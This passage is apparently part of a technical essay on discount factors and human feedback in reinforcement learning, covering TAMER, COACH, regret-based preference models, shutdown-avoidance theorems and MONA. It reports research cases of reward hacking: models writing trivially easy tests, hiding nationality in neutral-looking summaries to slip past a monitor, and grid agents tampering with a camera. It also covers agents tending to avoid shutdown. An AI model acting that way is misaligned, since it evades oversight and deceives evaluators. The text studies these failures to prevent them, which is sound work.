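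Removing the end of the episode also removes a deterrent. In an episodic task with mostly positive rewards, the robot avoids both the pit and the goal because either one would end the praise. If the task continues after a fall, the robot only receives the trainer's punishment and loses some time. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* shows how large this effect can be, again with programmed rewards. Its simulated robots received a penalty of 10 for each fall and then started again. Agents trained on the continuing version usually earned more reward per step than agents trained on the episodic one, but they also fell more often. With SAC, a popular algorithm, the humanoid fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps after continuing training and 1.4 times after episodic training.

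Raising the penalty for a fall from 1 to 100 largely solved this. The same humanoid fell about 2 times instead of 215, and its reward per step, not counting the penalties, hardly changed. A trainer teaching a robot in a continuing task likewise has to penalize failures strongly enough that the robot learns to avoid them.

### What Knox and Stone recommend

Knox and Stone recommend that an agent learning from human reward either be short-sighted or experience its task as continuing, even if the task naturally has an end. Their advice applies whenever a trainer might want to teach the agent to reach a goal, which they expect to be the case for almost any agent in an environment that offers many tasks.

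They advised designers of applications at the time to choose short-sighted learning, because any complex task would probably force the agent to concentrate its updates nearby. They recommended that researchers work on far-sighted learning in continuing tasks, which they expected to bring the largest advances once someone found an algorithm that could handle mostly positive rewards without visiting every state.

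## Feedback that already takes the future into account

The trainer in the corridor praises the robot for moving from A to B because B is on the way to her, although B itself has nothing she wants. Her feedback on that one move already reflects what she expects to happen later, so an agent that adds up such feedback over many steps can count the same future event several times.

Suppose she cares only about the robot's arrival, which is worth 1 to her, and discounts it with γ = 0.9. If she rates each move by the return it leads to, the four moves from A to E get 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A robot that always picks the highest-rated move walks straight to her. A robot that treats the ratings as rewards and adds them up, also discounting with γ = 0.9, gets 2.92 for the same walk. That is four times what the arrival is worth from A, because each rating already includes the arrival.

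These ratings also create a positive circuit. A step back from D to C gets 0.81, because the robot can still reach E two moves later, and a step from C to D gets 0.9. Starting from D, moving back and forth between the two squares is worth about 8.5, while entering E is worth 1. A robot that adds up the ratings avoids the trainer at any γ above about 0.18.

The problem disappears if she rates each move against the best one available. A move to the right then gets 0, and a step back from D gets 0.81 − 1, or −0.19. These ratings are optimal advantages, and they never add up to a positive total around a loop of moves. So whether an agent can safely add up people's judgements depends on what people compare each action with.

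### Judging a move against the agent's usual behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, propose that people compare an action with what the agent currently does. In their model, the feedback is the action's advantage relative to the agent's current policy. Suppose a state offers three actions worth 10, 6 and 0, and the agent nearly always takes the one worth 0. The action worth 6 then has an advantage of about 6. Once the agent has learned to take the action worth 10, the action worth 6 has an advantage of about −4. Such a trainer praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticises it once the agent usually does better. Her praise for the best action shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it.

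Earlier experiments found that trainers give less feedback as the agent improves, but the trainers may simply have been tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether people judge the same step differently depending on what the learner did before. Their participants taught a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. Each participant learned at the start that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight across the green tiles, alright dogs took a needlessly long way round, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

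The dogs followed a script. For two episodes each dog behaved as its label promised, and in the third every dog took the alright dog's route. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, and gave the first step of the third episode these ratings:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

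The same step earned praise after bad behaviour and criticism after better behaviour, so feedback depends on what the agent has been doing. But the ratings don't fit the proposed formula exactly. An alright dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet people criticised it at least as much as a good dog that had got worse. They seem to have compared the dog's behaviour with the best route as well as with its past behaviour.

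The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Ordinary policy-gradient methods have to estimate the advantage of each action from later rewards. COACH uses the trainer's feedback f in its place and changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a|s),

where α is the step size and the last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. The rule doesn't add up later feedback, so it has no γ. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, the updates follow the slope of the discounted return, and the discount factor in that return is the one in the trainer's head. This guarantee also assumes that later states count for less in the updates, through the same factor that most policy-gradient programs omit.

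Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can still behave suboptimally, whether trainers give advantages, plain rewards or feedback about the policy. They proved that E-COACH, a variant for episodic tasks, converges with all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses COACH's rule with feedback of only −1, 0 or 1. Such feedback gives the direction in which the agent should change but not the size of the change.

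MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. One of the researchers taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. Every piece of feedback also applied to earlier actions, with a weight that was multiplied by a constant factor for each step into the past. For ordinary feedback the factor was 0.95, which reaches back about 20 steps, or two thirds of a second. For a special reward of +4 it was 0.9999, which reaches back about five and a half minutes. The trainer could therefore choose whether each reward applied to the last moment or to a whole sequence of actions.

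For comparison, the same person trained the robot with TAMER, Knox and Stone's short-sighted method. TAMER learned the three simplest behaviours but tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer gave many quick rewards for staying still near a ball. When the trainer later gave a single reward for staying still again, the robot drove off. TAMER treats each reward as a sample of the correct reward for the action, so one small reward made its estimate for staying still drop below its estimate for moving forward. With COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. But this was a demonstration by one expert who knew both algorithms, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary users would fare.

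### Two models of how people compare behaviour

Many systems learn from comparisons instead of scores. In a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person looks at two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and says which is better. To infer rewards from these answers, the designer has to assume something about how people choose.

Most designers assume that people add up the rewards within each segment. The total is the segment's partial return, R. The probability that someone prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

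P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))),

which is one half when the totals are equal and approaches 1 as R₁ pulls ahead.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. It is the sum, over the steps of the segment, of

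V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a),

where the stars mean that the agent behaves optimally afterwards. Each term is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. The probability of preferring segment 1 has the same form as before, with regret₂ − regret₁ in place of R₁ − R₂. If chance plays no part and γ = 1, the sum simplifies to

regret = V\*(start) − (R + V\*(end)).

Regret depends on the partial return of a segment and on how good the agent's position is at the segment's start and end.

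Suppose every move in the corridor has a reward of −1 and γ = 1. One segment shows the robot walking from B to D, and another shows it walking from D to B. Both have a partial return of −2, so the first model predicts that people choose between them at random. The walk towards the trainer has a regret of 0, while the walk away has a regret of 4, because the robot makes two moves and needs two more to return to its starting point. The regret model therefore predicts a 98 per cent chance that people prefer the walk towards her.

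Knox and colleagues tested both models on people's choices in a simulated delivery task. A van on a 10-by-10 grid earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Moves cost money, and some squares held coins or roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who understood the task poorly or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 of the 143 participants.

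They measured how well each model predicted choices it had not been fitted to, using a loss that is lower for better predictions. The loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 54 per cent for partial return and 50 per cent for guessing. The difference is modest, and much of what people chose remains unexplained. But people's choices did depend on where a segment started and ended, even among pairs with the same difference in partial return.

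The regret model had a clearer advantage when Knox and colleagues used it to learn rewards and then computed the best policy for those rewards. It led to near-optimal driving more often with roughly 20 to 90 preferences, though both models did so every time with several hundred or more. The researchers had also collected extra comparisons only to help the partial-return model, which had done worse than random driving without them.

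Knox and colleagues tested a model of a person who considers how good the end of a segment is but ignores how good the start was. Learning with the regret model worked as well or better, which is some evidence that people do subtract the value of the starting state.

The delivery task can't show exactly what people compare, because its moves had no random effects. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes regret from the change in expected return, which also includes luck. The two are identical when nothing is random, but they differ when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, because the purchase was a bad decision with a good outcome.

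### How γ can stop mattering

To learn from comparisons, a program fits a function g(s, a) whose totals over the segments best predict people's choices. The partial-return and regret models both add up one number per step and pass the difference between the segments' totals through the same curve. If people follow the regret model, the function that best predicts their choices is the optimal advantage, but a designer who assumes the partial-return model will call it the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what happens when the designer then trains an agent to collect advantages as if they were rewards.

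With an exact advantage function, nothing goes wrong, and the choice of γ makes no difference. The optimal advantage of the best action in any state is zero, and every other action has a negative one. The proof needs only this property, so it holds for any rewards whose highest value in every state is zero:

1. No reward is above zero, so no return is above zero, whatever γ is.
2. Every state has an action with a reward of exactly zero. An agent that always takes such actions has a return of zero.
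3. The best possible return from every state is therefore zero, so V\*(s) = 0 everywhere.
4. By the Bellman equation, Q\*(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. That value is zero, so Q\*(s, a) equals the immediate reward.
5. The best actions are therefore those with the highest immediate reward, and γ has dropped out.

The corridor with 0 for every move right and −1 for every move left meets the condition, so the robot there comes to the trainer at every γ. On D, entering E is worth 0, and stepping back is worth −1 + γ × 0 = −1 for every γ. Whether the episode ends at E doesn't matter either, because starting again is also worth 0.

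The trainer must give 0 only for moves she wants. If she also gives 0 for moves in the other direction, the proof still holds, but every policy is optimal and the robot has no incentive to reach the goal.

An agent with these rewards doesn't need reinforcement learning, since it can take the action with the highest value of g. Treating g as a reward and planning ahead leads to the same policy with more work. Still, in 100 simulated grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true rewards, because each advantage immediately shows whether a move was right.

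### How errors bring the loops back

A program learns only an approximation of the advantage, so the highest learned value in a state may not be exactly zero. Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of g. If both segments have the same length, adding a constant to g raises both totals equally and doesn't change any predicted choice.

Suppose the program learns the corridor's advantages with 0.6 added to each, so that a move right gets 0.6 and a move left gets −0.4. An agent that takes the action with the highest value still walks straight to the trainer. But for an agent that adds the values up, the trip from D to C and back now earns 0.2, a positive circuit, and this agent never enters E if γ is above about 0.88. If the program had added 0.4 instead, the circuit would total −0.2 and the agent would reach the trainer at every γ.

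Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 90 very small grid worlds. They generated artificial preferences from the regret model, varied the number of preferences, the segment length and the amount of noise, and compared the two ways of using the learned function in 1,080 runs. The two uses gave different results in only 75 runs. The researchers explain these differences by looking at the loop whose learned values add up to the highest total. If that total is positive, an agent that adds up the values never ends the episode, and if it is negative, the agent always ends it. Either tendency can be right or wrong, depending on the task. This explanation correctly predicted which use would do better in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal.

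The small number of differences is reassuring but may not hold in larger tasks. Knox and colleagues don't know what determines the sign of the highest loop total, so a designer can't predict whether an agent will seek the end of the episode or avoid it.

A designer could subtract the highest value in each state from all the values in that state, so that the highest becomes zero. In the 90 grid worlds, this removed every difference between the two agents. Knox and colleagues advise against it because people might follow the partial-return model after all. In that case, the learned function would be a real reward, and subtracting a different amount in each state could change which policy is best.

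They prefer to fix the level of g through the data. The designer keeps segments in which the episode ends early, rather than discarding them, and fills the remaining steps with zero-reward "transitions" from the end state to itself. Comparing such a segment with one in which the agent keeps moving then gives information about the level of g, because a constant added to g no longer cancels out. In 30 larger grid worlds, this moved the highest values closer to zero, though not all the way. Agents that added up the learned values performed poorly without these added transitions.

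Even if people follow the partial-return model exactly, the level of the rewards remains undetermined, and adding a constant to every true reward can also make the agent avoid the goal. Knox and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why researchers often give every episode the same length. The agent then can't control how many rewards it collects. Knox and Stone removed that control in a similar way by letting the task continue.

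### When an agent collects value as if it were reward

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a more dangerous mistake, in which the learned reward of a state includes some of its value. A person may choose vegetables over ice cream because she likes them, or because she wants to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell which reason applies may treat a means to her goal as the goal itself.

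The paper's example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each step it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a reward of M. After the goal it returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, always moving on earns about 0.97 per step on average. Staying in the intermediate state forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Yet the intermediate state is valuable because the goal is one move away. Its value is about 97 above the common state's, while the goal's is about 99 above.

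If the agent receives these values as rewards, it can collect 97 at every step by staying where it is. Moving on would bring a single 99, followed by about 100 steps in the common state. The agent therefore stays, even if it is quite short-sighted. If it collects each reward on arriving in a state, including when it stays, it moves on to the goal only when γ is below about 0.02. With γ = 0 it would behave perfectly, since 99 is more than 97.

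With these numbers, a reward made up of 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent value is enough to make an agent that maximises average reward stay in the intermediate state forever. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, however small the share of value, the agent does as badly as possible once M is large enough and ε small enough.

They also show how such a reward can arise from comparisons. Suppose people judge a segment by its rewards plus the value of its final state, but a program assumes they judge by rewards alone. If the program compares single steps from the same starting state and learns one number per state, that number is the state's value plus a constant.

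Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case in video games, involving agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. The agent stayed at the top rung because the learned reward was high for being close to the key. The agent needed the key to complete the level, but completing it would have ended the game and all further reward. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsive habits. It earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and loses its source of reward when the patient recovers.

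They expect trouble when high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can stay in, or easily return to, valuable states that have little reward of their own. But their proofs that the agent does as badly as possible cover only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### Why advantage is safe and value is not

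An action's value and its advantage both account for future reward, and they rank the actions in any given state in the same order. The advantage is the action's value minus V\*(s), the value the agent already had. In the three-state example, the advantage is about −1.97 for staying in the intermediate state and 0 for moving on. An agent that receives advantages as its reward therefore moves on at every γ.

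The subtraction works because it charges the agent for its starting position before paying it for its new one. If γ = 1 and nothing is random, the advantage of a step is

r + V\*(next state) − V\*(current state).

Over several steps, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel. In a loop, the start and end are the same state, so their values cancel too and only the true rewards remain. The agent can't gain by approaching a goal repeatedly, because it loses as much value when it retreats as it gained when it approached. If it collects values without the subtraction, it gains from every approach and loses nothing when it retreats.

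Programmers use the same idea when they add hints to the rewards they write. Knox and colleagues point out that a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell assigns each state a number, then adds γ times the next state's number to the reward and subtracts the current state's number. This never changes the best policy for that γ. If the numbers are the true optimal values, the resulting reward is the optimal advantage.

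This also explains why two groups of researchers who both assume that people look ahead reach such different conclusions. Knox and colleagues assume that people take the value of the starting state into account and that the program learns a number for each action in each state. In Marklund and colleagues' analysis, every comparison starts from a shared state, so its value cancels out, and the program learns a number for each state alone. The program cannot learn from such data to subtract the starting value. Whether it is safe to add up a learned reward therefore depends on how people think, which segments they compare, and what form the program gives the reward.

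### Language models and the next turn

When developers train chatbots with RLHF, a rater typically reads a conversation and chooses between two possible replies. Each reply is one action, so the segments are one step long. Training then rewards the model for the score of its current reply and ignores the scores of later ones, so γ is 0 across turns. (The model writes each reply token by token and usually receives the score after the last token, but that is a way of producing a single action and doesn't involve the user.)

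Knox and colleagues examined this practice in systems such as the original ChatGPT and Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind. They found no explanation for the choice of γ = 0. If raters follow the partial-return model, their comparisons contain no information about γ, because a single reward is not discounted. The program would learn the same rewards whatever γ the designer intended, even though the best policy for a conversation of many turns could depend on γ.

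If raters follow the regret model, training with γ = 0 makes sense, because the learned score approximates the optimal advantage and the model should choose the reply with the highest score. This changes only the justification for the program. For example, a rater may prefer a reply that asks a clarifying question to one that guesses, because she expects the question to lead to a better answer later. Training with γ = 0 then teaches the model to ask, even though the benefit comes in a later turn. A designer can also deliberately ask overseers for scores that account for later effects, which is the idea behind approval reward.

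The justification for γ = 0 fails if raters don't look ahead. If they prefer whichever reply is more pleasant to read, their ratings don't train the model to account for later turns, and with γ = 0 nothing else does either.

Raising γ as a remedy could create new problems. Raters compare replies to the same conversation, so anything that depends only on the conversation cancels out. The learned score may therefore be the advantage plus an arbitrary bonus for each point in a conversation. At γ = 0 the bonus has no effect, because the model can't change the conversation so far. At a higher γ, the model can earn more reward by steering users towards points with a high bonus. If clarifying questions tend to score well in absolute terms, it could also earn more by asking one after another.

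Knox and colleagues recommend that designers who want a reward for use across turns infer it with the regret model, which is meant to produce a true reward that an agent can add up. This is computationally difficult because the program has to estimate optimal advantages for its current guess at the reward, and that guess changes with every round of training. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a 2023 method called contrastive preference learning avoids this problem by using the regret model to learn a policy directly. They add that, as far as they know, developers have not yet widely used preferences over several turns in training.

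Learning across turns is easier when the rewards contain no forecasts, because adding them up doesn't count any future result twice. For example, Baronio and colleagues used γ = 0.4 across turns to train a model to write kernels for graphics processors. Its scores came from a program that measured the correctness and speed of each attempt.

### Whose discount factor the agent learns

A rater who looks ahead must weigh later outcomes against earlier ones, so her judgements already include a discount factor. The designer then chooses one γ for inferring rewards from those judgements and another for training the agent. In 2022, Knox and colleagues suspected that all three should be the same, but called this advice speculative because nobody had studied the question rigorously.

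A mismatch in γ may not show until circumstances change. Suppose a rater discounts with γ = 0.95 and compares a reward of 1 now with a reward of 3 in ten steps. Waiting is worth about 1.80 to her, so she prefers it. A program that assumes γ = 0.89 can match the strength of her preference only by inferring that the later reward is about 5.76 instead of 3. An agent that plans with this inferred reward and γ = 0.89 then waits, as she would. But the inferred reward makes up for the wrong γ only at a ten-step delay. If the delay grows to 20 steps, waiting is still worth 1.08 to her but only 0.56 to the agent, so the agent takes the reward of 1 now.

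An agent that learns its trainer's advantages instead of her rewards needs no γ, but what it learns applies only to the situation she judged. It has learned that waiting is better, so it would keep waiting even if the delay grew to 100 steps, when the reward of 3 would be worth only about 0.02 to her. Knox and colleagues mention this as a reason to learn rewards, which can carry over better when the environment changes.

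Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, a program that doesn't know the rater's γ can still find a reward function and a γ that together give the right set of optimal policies, though the pair may differ from the rater's own. The partial-return model lacks this property when segments are one step long. The proof assumes that the rater discounts exponentially, but people often don't. Knox and colleagues think hyperbolic discounting might describe raters better, and they are sceptical of fixing γ below 1 when inferring rewards.

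Designers often train with a lower γ than the task calls for because agents learn more reliably that way. Knox and colleagues expect this need to be temporary, and they did most of their analysis without discounting. For now, a designer may infer rewards at one γ and train at another, although Knox and colleagues recommend using the same γ for both.

Designers could also try to change how raters judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to bring people's choices closer to a chosen preference model. They showed participants the partial return or regret of each segment, trained them to apply one of the models, or only changed the wording of the question. The first two methods worked well for both models. Rewording the question had weaker effects, significant only for some models and settings. In a follow-up experiment, trained participants were given a new task, and the choices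 of those trained on one of the models did not conform to that model, perhaps because the procedure had tired them. The models in these experiments assumed no discounting, so it remains unknown whether raters could learn to judge with a particular γ.

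## Short-sighted optimisation as a protection against reward hacking

Unlike in the examples so far, agents in richer environments can affect how their rewards are determined, for example by choosing what their overseer sees. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step for honest work. It can also spend one unrewarded step making its evaluator more generous, and then receive 1.2 per step for the same work. Honest work has a return of 1/(1−γ), and influencing the evaluator has a return of 1.2γ/(1−γ), so influencing the evaluator has the higher return if γ is above about 0.83. If it raised later rewards by only 1 per cent, the threshold would be about 0.99. At γ = 0, honest work always has the higher return, however much the agent could gain later by influencing the evaluator.

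Reward hacking means getting high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) distinguishes two forms. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps that only work together, such as influencing an evaluator and then collecting the generous scores. Short-sighted training may protect against the multi-step form.

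A low γ rules out multi-step reward hacking only if it is 0. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away keeps about a thousandth of its value, but a reward of 2,000 at that distance still outweighs a reward of 1 now. A designer who can't limit what an agent might gain later has to set γ to 0 or ignore rewards after a chosen number of steps.

### How γ affects the incentive to gain influence

An agent can also increase its later rewards by acquiring resources or staying switched on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examine this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by asking which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions an agent could have in a given environment.

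Suppose an agent can let its operator switch it off, or it can walk into a hallway and from there into one of several rooms, where it can stay forever. The off state, the hallway and each room have their own reward per step, and the agent goes on receiving the reward of the off state after it is off. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, then staying on is optimal for a share of reward functions equal to

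(1−γ)/2 + γ · n/(n+1),

where n is the number of rooms.

| γ | Staying on is optimal, 3 rooms | Staying on is optimal, 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Suppose an agent can either be switched off or enter a hallway that leads to 99 rooms. At γ = 0 it compares the off state only with the hallway, and neither is more likely to have the higher reward. As γ rises, the best room's reward has more influence on the agent's choice, and the best of 99 rooms almost always has a higher reward than the off state. A short-sighted agent may still avoid being switched off, but only if the hallway happens to have the higher reward.

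Turner and colleagues prove a more general version for agents that maximise average reward, without assuming that the rewards are independent or evenly spread. If a reward function makes the off state best, swapping the off state's reward with that of one of the rooms produces a reward function that makes staying on best. So among all the ways of assigning the same set of rewards to states, at least half make staying on best, and usually more do. They conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even though most of them are very different from the game's own score.

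Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as the best return the agent could get from there, averaged over possible reward functions. The definition leaves out the reward for the current state and scales the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. Some of their results about power and optimal actions hold at every γ, but these require one option to contain an exact copy of everything the other offers, and few environments are that regular. Their result about shutdown requires much less regularity but applies only to agents that maximise average reward. They conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 also tend to accumulate resources, at the expense of any other agents in the environment.

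Blackwell-optimal policies also maximise average reward. This gives some support for extending the shutdown result to γ close enough to 1, although how close depends on the rewards.

These theorems assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely, and an agent that behaves optimally. Real agents rarely meet either condition, though Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over. Designers also don't pick rewards at random, so even if most possible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, a careful designer might choose one that doesn't. The results therefore don't show how likely a particular system is to resist its operator.

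### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Setting γ to 0 removes the incentive to prepare for later rewards, but it also leaves the robot on square A with no reason to set off towards a reward at E. In TAMER, the trainer solves this by praising each useful move. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed a more general scheme, which he called approval-directed agents. Farquhar and colleagues describe its aim as similar to theirs. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if she thought about it carefully, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Any planning for the future comes from the overseer, who can consider an action's later effects when she rates it.

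The overseer has to rate actions by how good or bad their outcomes would be, not just by which action is best, because the agent may be unsure of facts that she knows. Suppose a robot estimates a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse under it, and its overseer knows whether it will. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the robot crosses. If she would instead give 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a detour and −100 for a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of about −0.01, so the robot takes the detour.

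Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, turned this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. At each step, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

The instantaneous reward rᴵ is the task's reward for the current step. The approval reward rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The objective includes no later rewards, so γ is 0. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of the method's inventors, describes the approval as "a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good".

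Approval can come from a rule written by hand, a person's scores, a model of people's preferences, or another AI system that checks each step against written principles. Giving approval can be slow and expensive, because training doesn't have to happen in real time. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could even commission a research project to evaluate a step. But the overseer must not base approval on what actually happened after the action.

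A MONA agent's performance depends on how well the overseer predicts the consequences of its actions. If the overseer's approval reward rᴬ equals the expected value of the next state under the best policy, discounted as the task requires, then rᴵ + rᴬ is the optimal Q(s, a), and an agent that maximises it one step at a time behaves optimally over the whole task. If rᴬ instead reflects how an expert would continue from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose one move in a game is worth 10 and another is worth 7 if the expert plays every later move, but the expert usually plays the second. An agent that imitates the expert gets 7, while the MONA agent chooses the first move and gets 10.

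A MONA agent never adds up these forecasts of value over many steps, so they can't create positive circuits for it.

### What a MONA agent still has reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues analyse MONA's incentives with causal influence diagrams, which have an arrow wherever one quantity affects another. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something in its objective. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent's objective includes all later rewards, so it has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent's objective contains only the current reward and approval, so it has an incentive to control these and the immediate result of its action, but nothing later.

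A MONA agent's objective for the current step doesn't include approval of later steps, so the agent can't gain by making the overseer easier to impress next time. It can still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

The theorem describes only what the objective rewards, so an agent may still stumble into a multi-step hack if the first step earns high reward or approval for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove in general that looking less far ahead reduces reward hacking, or even that it lowers total reward. In one of their examples, an agent that considers only one step gets a total reward of 91, while one that considers two steps gets −91. They argue that hacks found by accident are much less dangerous than hacks an agent has learned to seek out, because bad strategies that look good are hard to find by chance.

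### Experiments with language models

The team tested MONA on two language model tasks, each with two steps. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards at each step. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the reward for the second.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. A separate language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. Farquhar and colleagues judged the final programs with a set of good tests that they didn't use in training. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

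With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that a poor program could pass them. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on the separate tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote much better programs. Both methods produced models that tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this strategy. The plots show ten training runs for each method.

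The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried and learned.

In the second task, the model had to decide on loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the loan based only on this summary. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it in 70 per cent of cases. A correct decision received a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

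In five training runs per method, MONA models scored about 0.4 and ordinary models scored higher. Neither kind triggered the monitor much. To find out how the ordinary models got their higher scores, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, leaving the decision they counted as correct the same. The MONA models' scores hardly changed, but the ordinary models' scores fell sharply, which showed that these models' decisions depended on nationality. They had learned to convey it indirectly in summaries that seemed neutral to the monitor.

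In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still conveyed nationality only indirectly. They think this is because Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that far-sighted training can teach a model to pass hidden information to its next step, but it doesn't show that the monitor's penalty caused the concealment.

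A further task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude across auctions. The agents tried various ways of colluding but settled on normal bidding, as they did under MONA. The team suspects the learning setup was at fault. Far-sighted training gives an agent a reason to find such strategies, but the agent may be too weak a learner to settle on them, as some of the virtual dogs were.

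### Varying the horizon and the quality of approval

The third experiment used a grid world in which the agent's planning horizon ranged from one step to the whole episode. The agent's task was to push one block into a hole. A camera monitored the hole, and the episode ended when it detected a block going in. Each block earned a reward of 1, and each step carried a penalty of 0.01. If the agent first interfered with the camera, it could push in a second block and earn a second reward. That reward outweighed the step penalties, which could total at most 0.5 in a 50-step episode, so a fully far-sighted agent had an incentive to interfere.

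The approval reward came from the value function of a policy that did the task as intended, with random noise added to imitate an overseer of limited foresight. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in one block and stopped. As the horizon grew, agents interfered with the camera more often. Noisier approval made short-sighted agents less reliable at the task, so they needed to look further ahead to do well. Even with a lot of noise, there was at least one horizon at which agents performed well without reward hacking.

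Without any approval, agents also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they avoided reward hacking better than agents with very noisy approval. In a version of the grid where interfering with the camera took more blocks, and therefore more steps, agents could look further ahead before they began to interfere. A designer who knew the length of the shortest undesired strategy could set the horizon just below it. In practice she doesn't know this length, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend estimating it cautiously.

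These agents had a fixed horizon, not a discount factor between 0 and 1. Rewards within the horizon count fully or nearly so, and later rewards don't count at all. In the general version of MONA, approval covers only what happens after the horizon, so the agent doesn't count the same future twice. However, a horizon that moves forward with the agent can make its plans inconsistent, as in Lattimore and Hutter's example of an agent that waits forever. MONA with a one-step horizon avoids this because it is ordinary exponential discounting with γ = 0. With longer horizons, Farquhar and colleagues expect complicated interactions between an agent's present and later choices, though probably less harmful ones than under full far-sighted training.

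To test whether MONA worked only by making the agent less likely to try the undesired strategy, the team started training from a policy that always interfered with the camera. MONA training replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. So changing the incentives can remove a behaviour that the agent already has, at least in a small grid with a very good approval signal.

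### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer may think she could give better approval if she saw how things turned out. The researchers tested this in the loan task by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the decision, and using the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The agent that wrote the summary still had γ = 0 and no influence on how the copy learned. Yet it soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which swayed the copy's decisions. Using real outcomes as approval brought back the incentive that γ = 0 was supposed to remove.

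Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to arrive at an approval reward, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

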